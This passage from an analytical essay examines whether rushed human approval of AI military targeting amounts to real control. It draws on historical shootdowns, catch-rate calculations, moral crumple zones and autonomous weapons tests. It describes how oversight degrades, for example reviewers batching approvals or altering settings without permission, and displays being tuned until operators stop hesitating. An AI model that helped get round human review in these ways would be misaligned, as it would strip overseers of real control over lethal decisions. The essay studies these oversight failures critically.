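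Approval records could show which reading fits a particular headquarters better, but the military may not keep the right ones. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. A useful record would include how often reviewers refuse a recommendation. An auditor could compare that rate with the error rate in a sample that other people had checked slowly. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, as the officers said of Lavender, and reviewers refuse only 2%, they are catching at most a fifth of the mistakes.

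## Does rushed human approval amount to control?

An officer who approves a strike in a few seconds may still stop some mistakes, but that doesn't mean she controls the outcome. Her approval can be a formality because she has too little time, sees only what the machine shows her, can't tell why it recommended the strike, or will be in trouble if she refuses. Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place, though critics often treat these problems as one.

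### Why might an approval be empty?

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, write that when a machine sends people decisions faster than they can make them, they may bundle many recommendations into one approval, skip the required scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. An officer who approves 40 targets as a single package is formally in the loop for all of them but may not have judged any of them separately.

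Hill and Gerras compare rushed human approval to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind and hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, assumes they are keeping up, and orders the belt to go faster. A commander who sees only that the queue is empty could make the same mistake. Their real-world evidence is mainly the testimony about 20-second checks in Gaza, so their argument is mostly prediction, though plausible.

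Extra time helps little if the reviewer can consult only the machine. As part of his 1988 defense of the *Vincennes* crew, Admiral Crowe rightly said that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle. The crew needed to double-check only the aircraft's height, but a reviewer with no second source can't check even one fact.

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2026 that the debate over humans in the loop is a comforting distraction, because the person in charge can't understand an AI system's calculations before approving its recommendation. In an invented example, software recommends bombing a weapons depot at noon. The officer confirms from fresh photographs that the building is a depot. She can't see that the software favours noon because fire engines will be stuck in traffic, so the fire will spread to nearby houses. The information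 on her screen is accurate, but studying the photographs for another hour wouldn't reveal why the software chose noon.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, objects that commanders have never needed to understand how a weapon works internally. An officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike doesn't have to know the guidance algorithm, but she should know how the missile performs and how it fails. It argues that developers should test each component of targeting software in the same way and publish its error rates.

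Researchers can learn something about how a model behaves without looking inside it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models, all since superseded, in 90 simulated crises. One model chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and another chose 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian deaths also rose as the crises went on, so an officer who learned to trust a model early in a crisis could be misled later.

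Error rates would help a commander decide whether to use the software, but an officer can't use them to identify which of today's recommendations is wrong. They also apply only to conditions like those of the test. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Maoz's argument is therefore most convincing for unfamiliar situations. It explains less about the school in Minab, because the missing fact was in a separate database and understanding the software would not have revealed it.

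An officer may also have enough time and evidence to reject a target but face pressure to approve it. Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that incentives and political pressure can undermine military oversight even when it meets the formal requirement for a human in the loop. A better display wouldn't help this officer much if her commander judges her by how many targets she approves.

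### The moral crumple zone

If the person who approves a decision has little control over it, holding her responsible for the result may be unfair. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gave this problem its usual name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

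One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and didn't recover from it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong after the handover looks like pilot error. Human approval can similarly shift blame away from targeting software. Once an officer accepts a bad recommendation, the supplier can say its product only advised her. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a human in the loop shifts liability from the companies that provide AI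 to the people who use it.

Some accidents don't follow this pattern. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell mainly on the manufacturer. The technician could not see the malfunction, and inquiries had already found the cause by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

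The operator may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but the safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Whether that was fair depends partly on how much control she had.

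Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, tried to calculate an operator's share of control in an Israeli cheese factory. Their measure is

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is the operator's action, Y is what the machine indicates, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the machine's signal completely determines what the operator does, and 1 if the signal has no bearing on it.

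At the factory, a sensor signalled when a milk tank was empty, and the operator then flushed the tank with detergent. Only about one alert in 3,900 was false. Even when the operator suspected that a tank was still full, there was a 99.8% chance that it was empty, so the most economical policy was always to trust the alert. By this measure, an operator who did so had no responsibility. Douer and colleagues then described to five people at the factory a false alert that ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility to the operator in that case, while the other four assigned much more.

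The dairy example involved only five people and can't establish how armies assign blame, but the calculation helps show when automatic approval is defensible. Checking a tank cost 750 shekels, while spoiled milk cost about 5,000. An officer who considers killing a family 1,000 times worse than a delay should check whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about one in 1,000, provided that a check could reveal it. The measure also has a serious weakness. It records a reviewer's influence but not their judgement, so a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

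### Who paid for the shootdowns and bombings?

The aftermath of the *Vincennes* shootdown fits only half of Elish's pattern. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that identifying the type of aircraft still required human judgement. By that reasoning, Aegis couldn't be at fault for the misidentification, although Crowe recommended better displays.

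But Crowe cleared the people too. He wrote that Captain Rogers had done what his nation expected of him, and placed the main responsibility on Iran. The Los Angeles Times' early report, *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster*, said investigators had put most of the blame on one officer and decided against action reaching as high as the admiral commanding the Gulf task force. In the end nobody was punished, which surprised many naval officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

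When Rogers left the ship in 1989, he received the Legion of Merit, a high peacetime decoration, for his whole period in command. According to Time, the Navy also decorated Scott Lustig, the air-warfare officer whose letter of censure the defense secretary had withdrawn.

Other cases ended differently:

| Case | People closest to the decision | People further away |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | The Air Force dropped charges against one pilot and later barred both from flying duties for at least three years | A court martial acquitted an AWACS officer; no senior commander was tried |
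| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer | It reprimanded six others, including managers |
| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | The Air Force dropped manslaughter charges, reprimanded both pilots and fined Schmidt | Investigators criticised commanders, but none faced charges |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | The Air Force disciplined the drone crew without publishing the penalties | The US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded six officers, four of them senior |
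| Flight 752, 2020 | An Iranian court sentenced the missile unit's commander to 13 years in prison | Nine others received shorter sentences; the head of the aerospace force kept his post |

Iran's response fits the moral crumple zone best. The unit's commander received the longest sentence, while the senior officials who had left the airspace open were not punished. Victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. The American cases fit less well, because the penalties were mostly light and sometimes reached supervisors. The armed forces have a reason to protect crews, since a captain who expects prosecution for an honest mistake may hesitate when a real missile is coming.

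Still, no one who designed a confusing display or wrote a bad operating procedure is known to have been penalized in any of these cases, whether or not the operator was. After the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whom the new procedure had led into error.

Formal punishment is also an incomplete test, because Elish wrote mainly about public blame, which can harm an operator who never faces a court. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that operators may suffer moral injury, a lasting distress about having taken part in a wrong, when the public treats them as negligent after they had to decide too quickly or with the wrong information.

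### What a hurried reviewer catches

Rushed reviewers can miss many errors that careful ones would catch. In a hypothetical targeting cell, software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A rushed reviewer catches 20% of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 5% of the correct ones. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and also refuses 5% of the correct ones.

| | No review | Hurried review | Careful review |
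|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Correct recommendations stopped | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 10% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

The hurried reviewer approves 80 mistakes and the careful one approves 30, but in both cases the record shows that a named officer approved every strike.

The hurried reviewer still does better than chance. Her 65 refusals stop 20 mistakes, while 65 random refusals would stop only six or seven. But her other 45 refusals are wrong, so a commander who looks into them will find that she is wrong more than twice as often as she is right. He may well tell her to stop holding up good targets, and that pressure could make her review even less effective. The careful reviewer can defend her refusals more easily because only 39% of them are wrong.

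### How could anyone tell whether a check is real?

Testing whether rushed approval amounts to control would require measuring how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, because a reviewer can catch every mistake by rejecting everything. Testers could add recommendations they already know to be right or wrong to the queue, without warning the reviewers, and measure both rates at the normal pace of work. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices wrong coordinates may still miss that a target's label is seven years old.

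A rough answer doesn't take many test cases. Out of 20 planted mistakes, the hurried reviewer would catch about four and the careful one about 14, and chance would seldom make them look alike. Telling a 20% catch rate from a 30% one would take nearly 300 planted mistakes per reviewer.

The refusal rate alone can mislead. The hurried reviewer refuses 6.5% of recommendations, which seems reasonable when 10% of them are wrong, but she still misses four in five mistakes. Auditors also need to know why she missed them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests that logs should record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. Auditors could then distinguish an officer who overlooked a playground from one whose screen never showed it. The records should also show how often superiors reversed a refusal, and what happened to the careers of people who refused.

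Without these figures, confident claims on either side are hard to assess. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in the Iran war and that it is a mistake to think machines have pushed people out of the loop. That could be true of most of the campaign. But the US military hasn't published a catch rate for its targeting staff, so outsiders can't tell whether they stopped most bad recommendations or very few.

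No particular catch rate separates control from the appearance of control. A sensible minimum is that the reviewer refuses wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, since otherwise her approval is no evidence that a recommendation is correct. Above that minimum, how well she filters out mistakes can be measured, and control depends on how others use the measurement. A commander who knows that his reviewers catch 20% of mistakes, and who restricts the software to targets where that is tolerable, has more control than one who has never asked about the rate. Designers can provide some of that control even earlier.

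### What is a weak check still good for?

A weak check can still save lives. This one stops 20 wrong strikes out of 100 but also blocks 45 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as blocking a correct one. That is almost certainly true for a list of buildings that planners can resubmit the next day. With incoming missiles, 45 mistaken vetoes could mean 45 hits, and the hurried reviewer might do more harm than good.

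Requiring approval also limits the pace of attacks. An officer who takes 20 seconds over each target can approve at most 180 an hour, however many the software produces, and the delay gives other people a chance to find mistakes. If Schmidt had waited briefly at Tarnak Farm, he would have received the warning about friendly troops. But delay helps only if better information is coming, and the delay disappears if the officer starts approving targets in batches.

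Defenders of approval also point out that it gives investigators a named person to hold accountable. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, doubts that a human in the loop is much of a safeguard, but she expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for autonomous systems, as they already do for ships that run aground. Responsibility doesn't always require hands-on control. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer does better alone, but the pilots remain responsible.

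That arrangement works because the Navy knows how the computer performs and has told the pilot what to do. A reviewer with 20 seconds and an untested system is in a different position. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) recommends asking in advance whether a role demands too much of the nearest operator. If it does, the officer who set the pace is a better person to name as responsible. The person named can still distance herself from a wrong by blaming the software, which Drinkall discusses as "agency laundering".

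Finally, some people do refuse. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999, an American intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency on the target list and telephoned colleagues involved in the targeting. They didn't stop the strike. The CIA later praised him, so he seems not to have suffered for speaking up, but he lacked the authority to veto the strike. A headquarters is more likely to avoid such a mistake if it requires approval from someone like him than if he can only telephone colleagues.

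### When a weak check makes things worse

These benefits shrink if other people become careless because they know someone will check their work. Suppose the hurried reviewer joins the cell, and analysts who used to send 100 wrong recommendations now send 125. She stops 25, so 100 get through, as many as before she arrived. If the analysts sent more than 125, her presence would do harm. With the careful reviewer, they would have to send 333 before the benefit disappeared.

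Adding more weak checks may not solve this. Three hurried reviewers in a row would let through 51 of the original 100 mistakes, even if each noticed different things. One careful reviewer would let through 30. If the three hurried reviewers rely on the same screen, they may all miss the same 80 mistakes.

Human review can also reassure the people who decide how much to use the software. Kahn writes that having a human in the loop creates a "false sense of security". If a commander therefore doubles the list to 2,000 recommendations and the error rate stays the same, the hurried reviewer will approve 160 wrong ones, more than would have got through from the shorter list with no reviewer.

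Signs of this carelessness appeared before the Black Hawk shootdown and the Minab strike, but neither case shows how much more careful people would have been if they had expected no help. A headquarters could measure this in an exercise by telling some analysts that an officer will review their recommendations, telling others that nobody will, and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

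## Is speed a reason to let machines decide?

If a hurried reviewer stops few mistakes and makes the people around her less careful, a commander may reasonably ask why he shouldn't remove her and let the machine fire. He has a good case when the target is a very fast missile, because nobody could judge the shot in time. He needs different evidence when there are minutes, hours or days to decide.

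### Why let a machine fire by itself?

Some attacks are too fast for people to respond to. A rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 250 metres per second, arrives in 0.4 seconds. The crew would hardly have noticed it by then, so a defence that needed their approval for each interception could not stop it.

Machines also don't panic or tire. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a robot doesn't need to fire before checking its target. He says it may eventually have better sensors than a soldier, and that engineers can build it without fear or anger. He also thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort new facts to fit the story they expect, as Navy specialists suspected had happened on the *Vincennes*. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that such weapons could make the use of force more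 ethical if experienced operators use them under suitable controls.

Arkin's point about shooting first fits the Tarnak Farm bombing well. A drone that took the Canadians' gunfire for an attack could have kept circling until the controller answered, with nobody on board to protect. But this supports removing the pilot from the aircraft, since a person on the ground could still have made the decision.

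Machines' lack of emotion may also be a disadvantage. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that some of the most destructive violence in modern history, including genocide, was systematic. A machine without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes also lacks the pity and disgust that lead some of them to refuse orders.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) complains that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. The mistaken attacks of the past four decades support him, but they don't show that a machine would have done better. That depends on why each mistake happened. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the moral problem is the machine taking over a role that had rested on human judgement. If they are right, a weapon that made fewer mistakes could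 still be the wrong choice for killing people, though their objection is much weaker when the target is a missile.

A reviewer may also add nothing but delay. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that there is little point in using a machine if a reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having the reviewer if she doesn't. But a check can be much quicker than the work it checks. Assembling a target list can take a staff hours, while noticing a playground in a photograph takes seconds. The piece itself accepts that reviewers sometimes catch obvious errors that software is poorly suited to recognise.

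Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that testing such software can weaken the operator's check on it. Militaries test the software together with its operators, and if the operators keep distrusting correct recommendations, developers change the display until the operators trust them. In one of her examples, test staff hesitate whenever something near a legitimate target looks like a school bus but isn't one, so developers remove the misleading detail and the results improve. The finished system makes it easier for an operator to agree, but it may also hide the same detail when the object really is a school bus.

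The argument with the most political weight is that a rival may stop waiting for human approval. The Cipher Brief's piece argues that a side whose machines complete the whole decision cycle would be orders of magnitude faster than one that waits for a person. Its measurements come mainly from cyber security. It reports that the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first known attack using it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. But a missile strike can't be undone, as a bad software patch often can. The piece acknowledges that lethal decisions are harder, and limits its case to decisions in which speed is becoming the determining factor.

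The battlefield evidence is less direct. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026, Marks said that Russia had sped up its kill chain in Ukraine by creating a specialised drone command. In this account the gain came from organisation, new tactics and trained operators, so the example is mainly evidence that a rival can become faster without removing people.

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* identifies the communications link between a drone and its operator as another pressure towards autonomy. If an enemy jams the link, the drone must act alone or abandon its mission. This is a serious military problem, but it comes from losing contact with the operator, not from a need for faster decisions. Some drones in Ukraine partly solve it by flying the last stretch without a link after an operator has chosen the target.

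### When does a check cost more than it saves?

Let *p* be the share of a system's intended targets that are real missiles, and *c* the share of wrong shots that a reviewer stops. Let *d* be the share of real missiles that get through because she was slow or mistakenly refused. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, review is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *d*

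Suppose the reviewer stops 20% of wrong shots. If 99% of the intended targets are missiles, her review is worthwhile only if she lets through fewer than about 1 missile in 500. If half are missiles, the limit rises to 1 in 5. A fast attack therefore justifies automatic fire only where few harmless objects resemble the threat.

### What do automatic defences do?

For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire without human approval. The American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, protects a ship out to roughly a mile. In automatic mode, its radar searches for fast-moving objects on a course that could hit the ship. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second while the radar tracks both the target and the bullets, so the system can correct its aim. A missile travelling at 680 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in 2.2 seconds, which leaves the crew too little time to discuss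 whether to fire.

Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, gives a captain more choices. Davidovic explains that it has four levels of autonomy, which commanders combine in sets of instructions called doctrines. A captain might let it fire automatically at supersonic objects just above the sea, but require approval for anything higher and slower. The captain would make that judgement hours before an attack, with time to check a chart of local air routes.

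Some tanks have a similar defence. Israel's Trophy system detects an incoming rocket by radar, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle, and fires a burst of metal at the rocket only if it will hit. Trophy first stopped a rocket in combat in 2011.

These tasks are narrow because the target has a distinctive speed and path, and few harmless objects fly at a ship or tank that way. The weapon has a short range, and nobody has to judge a person's intentions. Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes *automated* systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous sensor data, from *autonomous* ones, which interpret an unstructured world and choose under uncertainty. A ship's gun is close to the automated end.

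The data can still be ambiguous. During the Silkworm attack that HMS *Gloucester* stopped in 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released clouds of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the strips and hit the battleship with several rounds. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both of the aircraft's crew members survived.

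*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that fully autonomous weapons are not new. The urgent change is that militaries are using modern AI in more varied settings than the earlier, limited systems faced. A good record at shooting down missiles is therefore little evidence of how well software will pick out people or buildings.

### Would a machine have fired?

Supporters and critics of autonomy cite the same accidents, so it helps to consider what would have happened if an autonomous system had replaced the person. This hypothetical system would have the same sensors and the same rules for opening fire, and would follow the rules exactly.

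| Case | Would it have fired? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | The system had classified the aircraft as a missile |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Yes | The system was tracking a missile that didn't exist |
| Minab school, 2026 | Yes | The database listed a military site |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Probably at the first jet, perhaps not at the second | IFF had failed, but friendly symbols were visible as the shooting began |
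| *Vincennes*, 1988 | It depends on the rule | The aircraft was climbing, but also approaching and silent |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | It depends on the data link | The radar aircraft had friendly IFF returns that the fighters lacked |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Unclear | The direction was wrong, but the height could have counted against firing |
| British convoy, 2003 | Unclear | The orange panels conflicted with the controller's answer |
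| Uruzgan, 2010 | Unclear | The system would have had to tell travellers from fighters |
| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | Probably not | The controller had ordered the pilots to hold fire |

In the two Patriot cases, the machine misclassified the target, so removing the crew would only have removed a chance to correct the error. The school case is similar, except that people had left the mistake in the database. Autonomy looks more promising in the *Vincennes* and Tarnak Farm cases, where people misread or disregarded good information.

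A proposed safeguard for autonomous weapons has the same limitation. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes software that checks each proposed shot against a set of permitted responses. If the shot falls outside the set, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so that it can try again, and warns the operator. A governor with a rule about hold-fire orders could have stopped the bomb at Tarnak Farm, but it would have allowed the shot at the Tornado, because the rules permit shooting down an incoming missile and the system had reported one. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a report in which Arkin described an early version of this work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

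Whether a machine would have spared the airliner in the *Vincennes* case depends on its rule. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved it. But Captain Rogers had announced that he would fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away, and it didn't turn. A machine following that rule would have fired about two minutes before he did. His hesitation left time for somebody to read out the aircraft's height, although nobody used that time.

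A rule against shooting at climbing aircraft also looks wise mainly because of this accident. A jet can launch an anti-ship missile without descending, and an enemy who knew the rule would do that. After an accident, people can nearly always find a rule that would have prevented it. It would be fairer to choose the rule first and then test it on both real attacks and harmless flights.

Such a test should include decisions that people got right. A system that acted only on the American warning displays of 1979 and 1980 would have mistaken test data and a faulty chip's output for nuclear attacks. If it had also checked the displays against the satellites and radars, it could have rejected both alarms faster than the officers did. The test should also include cases where people failed to fire. When Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, its Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby, and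 automatic fire might have saved some of the crew.

### Surprise, deception and shared mistakes

An enemy can learn what a machine looks for. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, describes an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent several days training a detection system on US Marines who were walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted across the field, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who disguised himself as a tree.

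Human sentries fall for tricks too, but one who saw a box creeping across a field would probably become suspicious without having been trained to spot that trick. The same ability helps people in situations that no designer foresaw. It also makes them unpredictable, which is why a narrow rule can outperform them in familiar situations.

Identical software can also repeat one error across a whole force. Suppose 100 ships each meet a friendly aircraft that is hard to identify on the same day. If human crews wrongly fire 2% of the time, independently of each other, they shoot down two aircraft on average. Now suppose the ships all run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's conditions trigger a hidden flaw that makes every ship fire. The software shoots down one aircraft on average, half as many as the crews. But it has a 1 in 100 chance of shooting down all 100, while the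 crews have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of shooting down ten or more.

A military that compared only average error rates would choose the software. Crews share training and briefings, so they aren't fully independent either, and the comparison somewhat overstates the software's disadvantage. Engineers can also correct a flaw in every copy once they know about it, but that helps only if the first mistake happens early enough for someone to warn the other ships.

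Fast systems could also provoke one another. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares this risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9% before prices recovered much of the loss within minutes. No outside authority can halt a battle between two enemies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

Suppose each side's system responds to the other's last move with 10% more force, and each response takes two seconds. The thirtieth response comes a minute after the exchange begins and is about 16 times as strong as the first. An officer might still be reading the initial alert. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles carries much less risk of escalation, because it doesn't attack the people who launched them. The risk grows when a system can respond by striking ships, launchers or bases. This weakens the argument for matching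 a rival's speed, since doing so also gives both sides less time to recognise a false alarm.

### Is the sky simpler than the street?

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks weapons that select and attack targets on their own may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. He rejects them for close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos argues that more data and computing power won't give a machine this kind of judgement.

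His view of ground combat is persuasive for current decisions about people, but his claim that the gap is permanent is harder to establish. He may be too optimistic about the sky and sea, the supposedly simpler setting, where the *Vincennes*, the *Gettysburg* and the Patriot batteries all misidentified aircraft.

The terrain probably matters less than what the weapon is allowed to shoot at and what else could be in the area. Trophy can protect a tank in a street battle because it aims at rockets, though its blast can endanger nearby soldiers. A system that shoots at aircraft over a busy strait has a harder time identifying targets, even with a clear view.

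### What have AI-flown fighters proved?

AI can now fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, says earlier flights proved that AI could pilot a jet in a dogfight. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, such systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and combat at longer distances is the next step. In July 2026 DARPA announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot on board switch between human and AI control.

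In tests in April 2026, the AI used live readings from an infrared sensor, which tracks an aircraft by its heat. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers usually give the AI simulated information about its target because real sensor readings are noisy and incomplete. D'Urso's (2026) *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* reports that the AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts in eight flights. A safety pilot was on board.

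The target was an American T-38 training jet that the testers had chosen in advance. The flights show that AI can use real data to reach a chosen aircraft, but not that it can tell whether the aircraft is an enemy. The T-38 closely resembles the F-5, a fighter that Iran flies, so an AI that can intercept both could still shoot down the wrong one. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 reached the Black Hawks without trouble but mistook them for enemy helicopters.

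A test of whether AI can identify targets would mix enemy aircraft with airliners, decoys and friendly jets whose IFF transponders had failed, and would count how often the AI shot at the wrong aircraft. None of the announced results include such a count. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's programme, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war.

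The US Air Force has also begun firing missiles from the drones that will accompany its crewed fighters. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired at a digital target, so there was no real aircraft to identify. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports a similar shot by a second type of drone. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot controlled one of the drones from the cockpit for the first time.

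The official account of the July shot, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general describing drones that can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a pilot approves one attack and the drone carries it out. But if the parameters cover an area or a class of aircraft, the pilot may be approving shots at targets nobody has seen yet.

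The Pentagon plans to field more such systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. US Southern Command had created a separate body with the same name in April. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes the new command as still only a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The command may also need new powers from Congress.

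When Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", he was referring mainly to purchasing. Buying drones faster doesn't require removing human approval of their shots. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter in which the officials in charge promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems are expanded. It is not yet clear whether the competitions will measure misidentification.

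### Does the argument cover attacks planned days ahead?

Militaries also want speed long before the last seconds of a missile's flight. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists turning intelligence into weapons faster among the strategy's aims, alongside drone swarms and software agents for managing battles. The case for automatic ship defence does little to support that aim, because a target such as a building will usually still be there after an hour's delay.

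In the comparison above, *d* becomes the share of worthwhile strikes lost to review. It is close to zero for buildings that planners can put back on the list the next day, so even a hurried reviewer is worth having. A slower one who catches more mistakes is better. The school in Minab was a target of this kind. US forces also had time to discover that the report about the Chinese ship was false, although aircraft were already in the air by then.

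Mobile targets are a harder case. A missile launcher may drive away before anyone reviews a fresh photograph, so a commander might authorise a weapon in advance to strike any launcher it finds in a marked area. Some existing weapons come close to this. Israel's Harpy drone circles a chosen area and attacks radars it detects transmitting. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and defining which targets a weapon may strike in an area, as long as the data are equally good.

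They may not stay equally good. A bus may stop beside a radar an hour after the commander approved the area, and the radar's signal won't reveal the bus. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the more the commander must foresee. Davidovic's argument is therefore stronger for a weapon that searches empty sea for a few minutes than for one that searches a town all night.

It can still make sense to move the human decision earlier when the final seconds are too short for a person to decide. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. This approach suits a captain who sets limits on his ship's automatic defences. Planners with a list of target buildings have less reason to delegate, since they can examine each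 one before any aircraft takes off.

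## What would let people supervise at speed?

A captain can do much of his supervising before an attack starts, by deciding what his ship may fire at automatically, where and for how long. An officer who must still judge individual cases needs to have few enough to handle. Most proposed remedies try to do one of these two things. Navies have used some of these remedies for decades, while others are supported by little more than argument.

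### Limits set in advance

Limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search reduces the number of harmless objects it can encounter. Suppose an object that the weapon would mistake for a target enters each square kilometre once every 100 hours. A weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes will encounter 0.01 such objects on average. One that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter ten, or 1,000 times as many.

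Diplomats have discussed such limits for years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts in Geneva, would have states limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. Limiting the number of attacks is useful against faults that nobody has foreseen. If a weapon must stop after two shots until a person releases it again, a hidden flaw can cause at most two mistakes before somebody checks.

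In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a stricter limit on target types, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This limit deals well with objects whose use changes, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon, because it excludes them. It does much less to prevent mistaken identity. The *Vincennes* crew thought they were firing at a fighter, which is military by nature.

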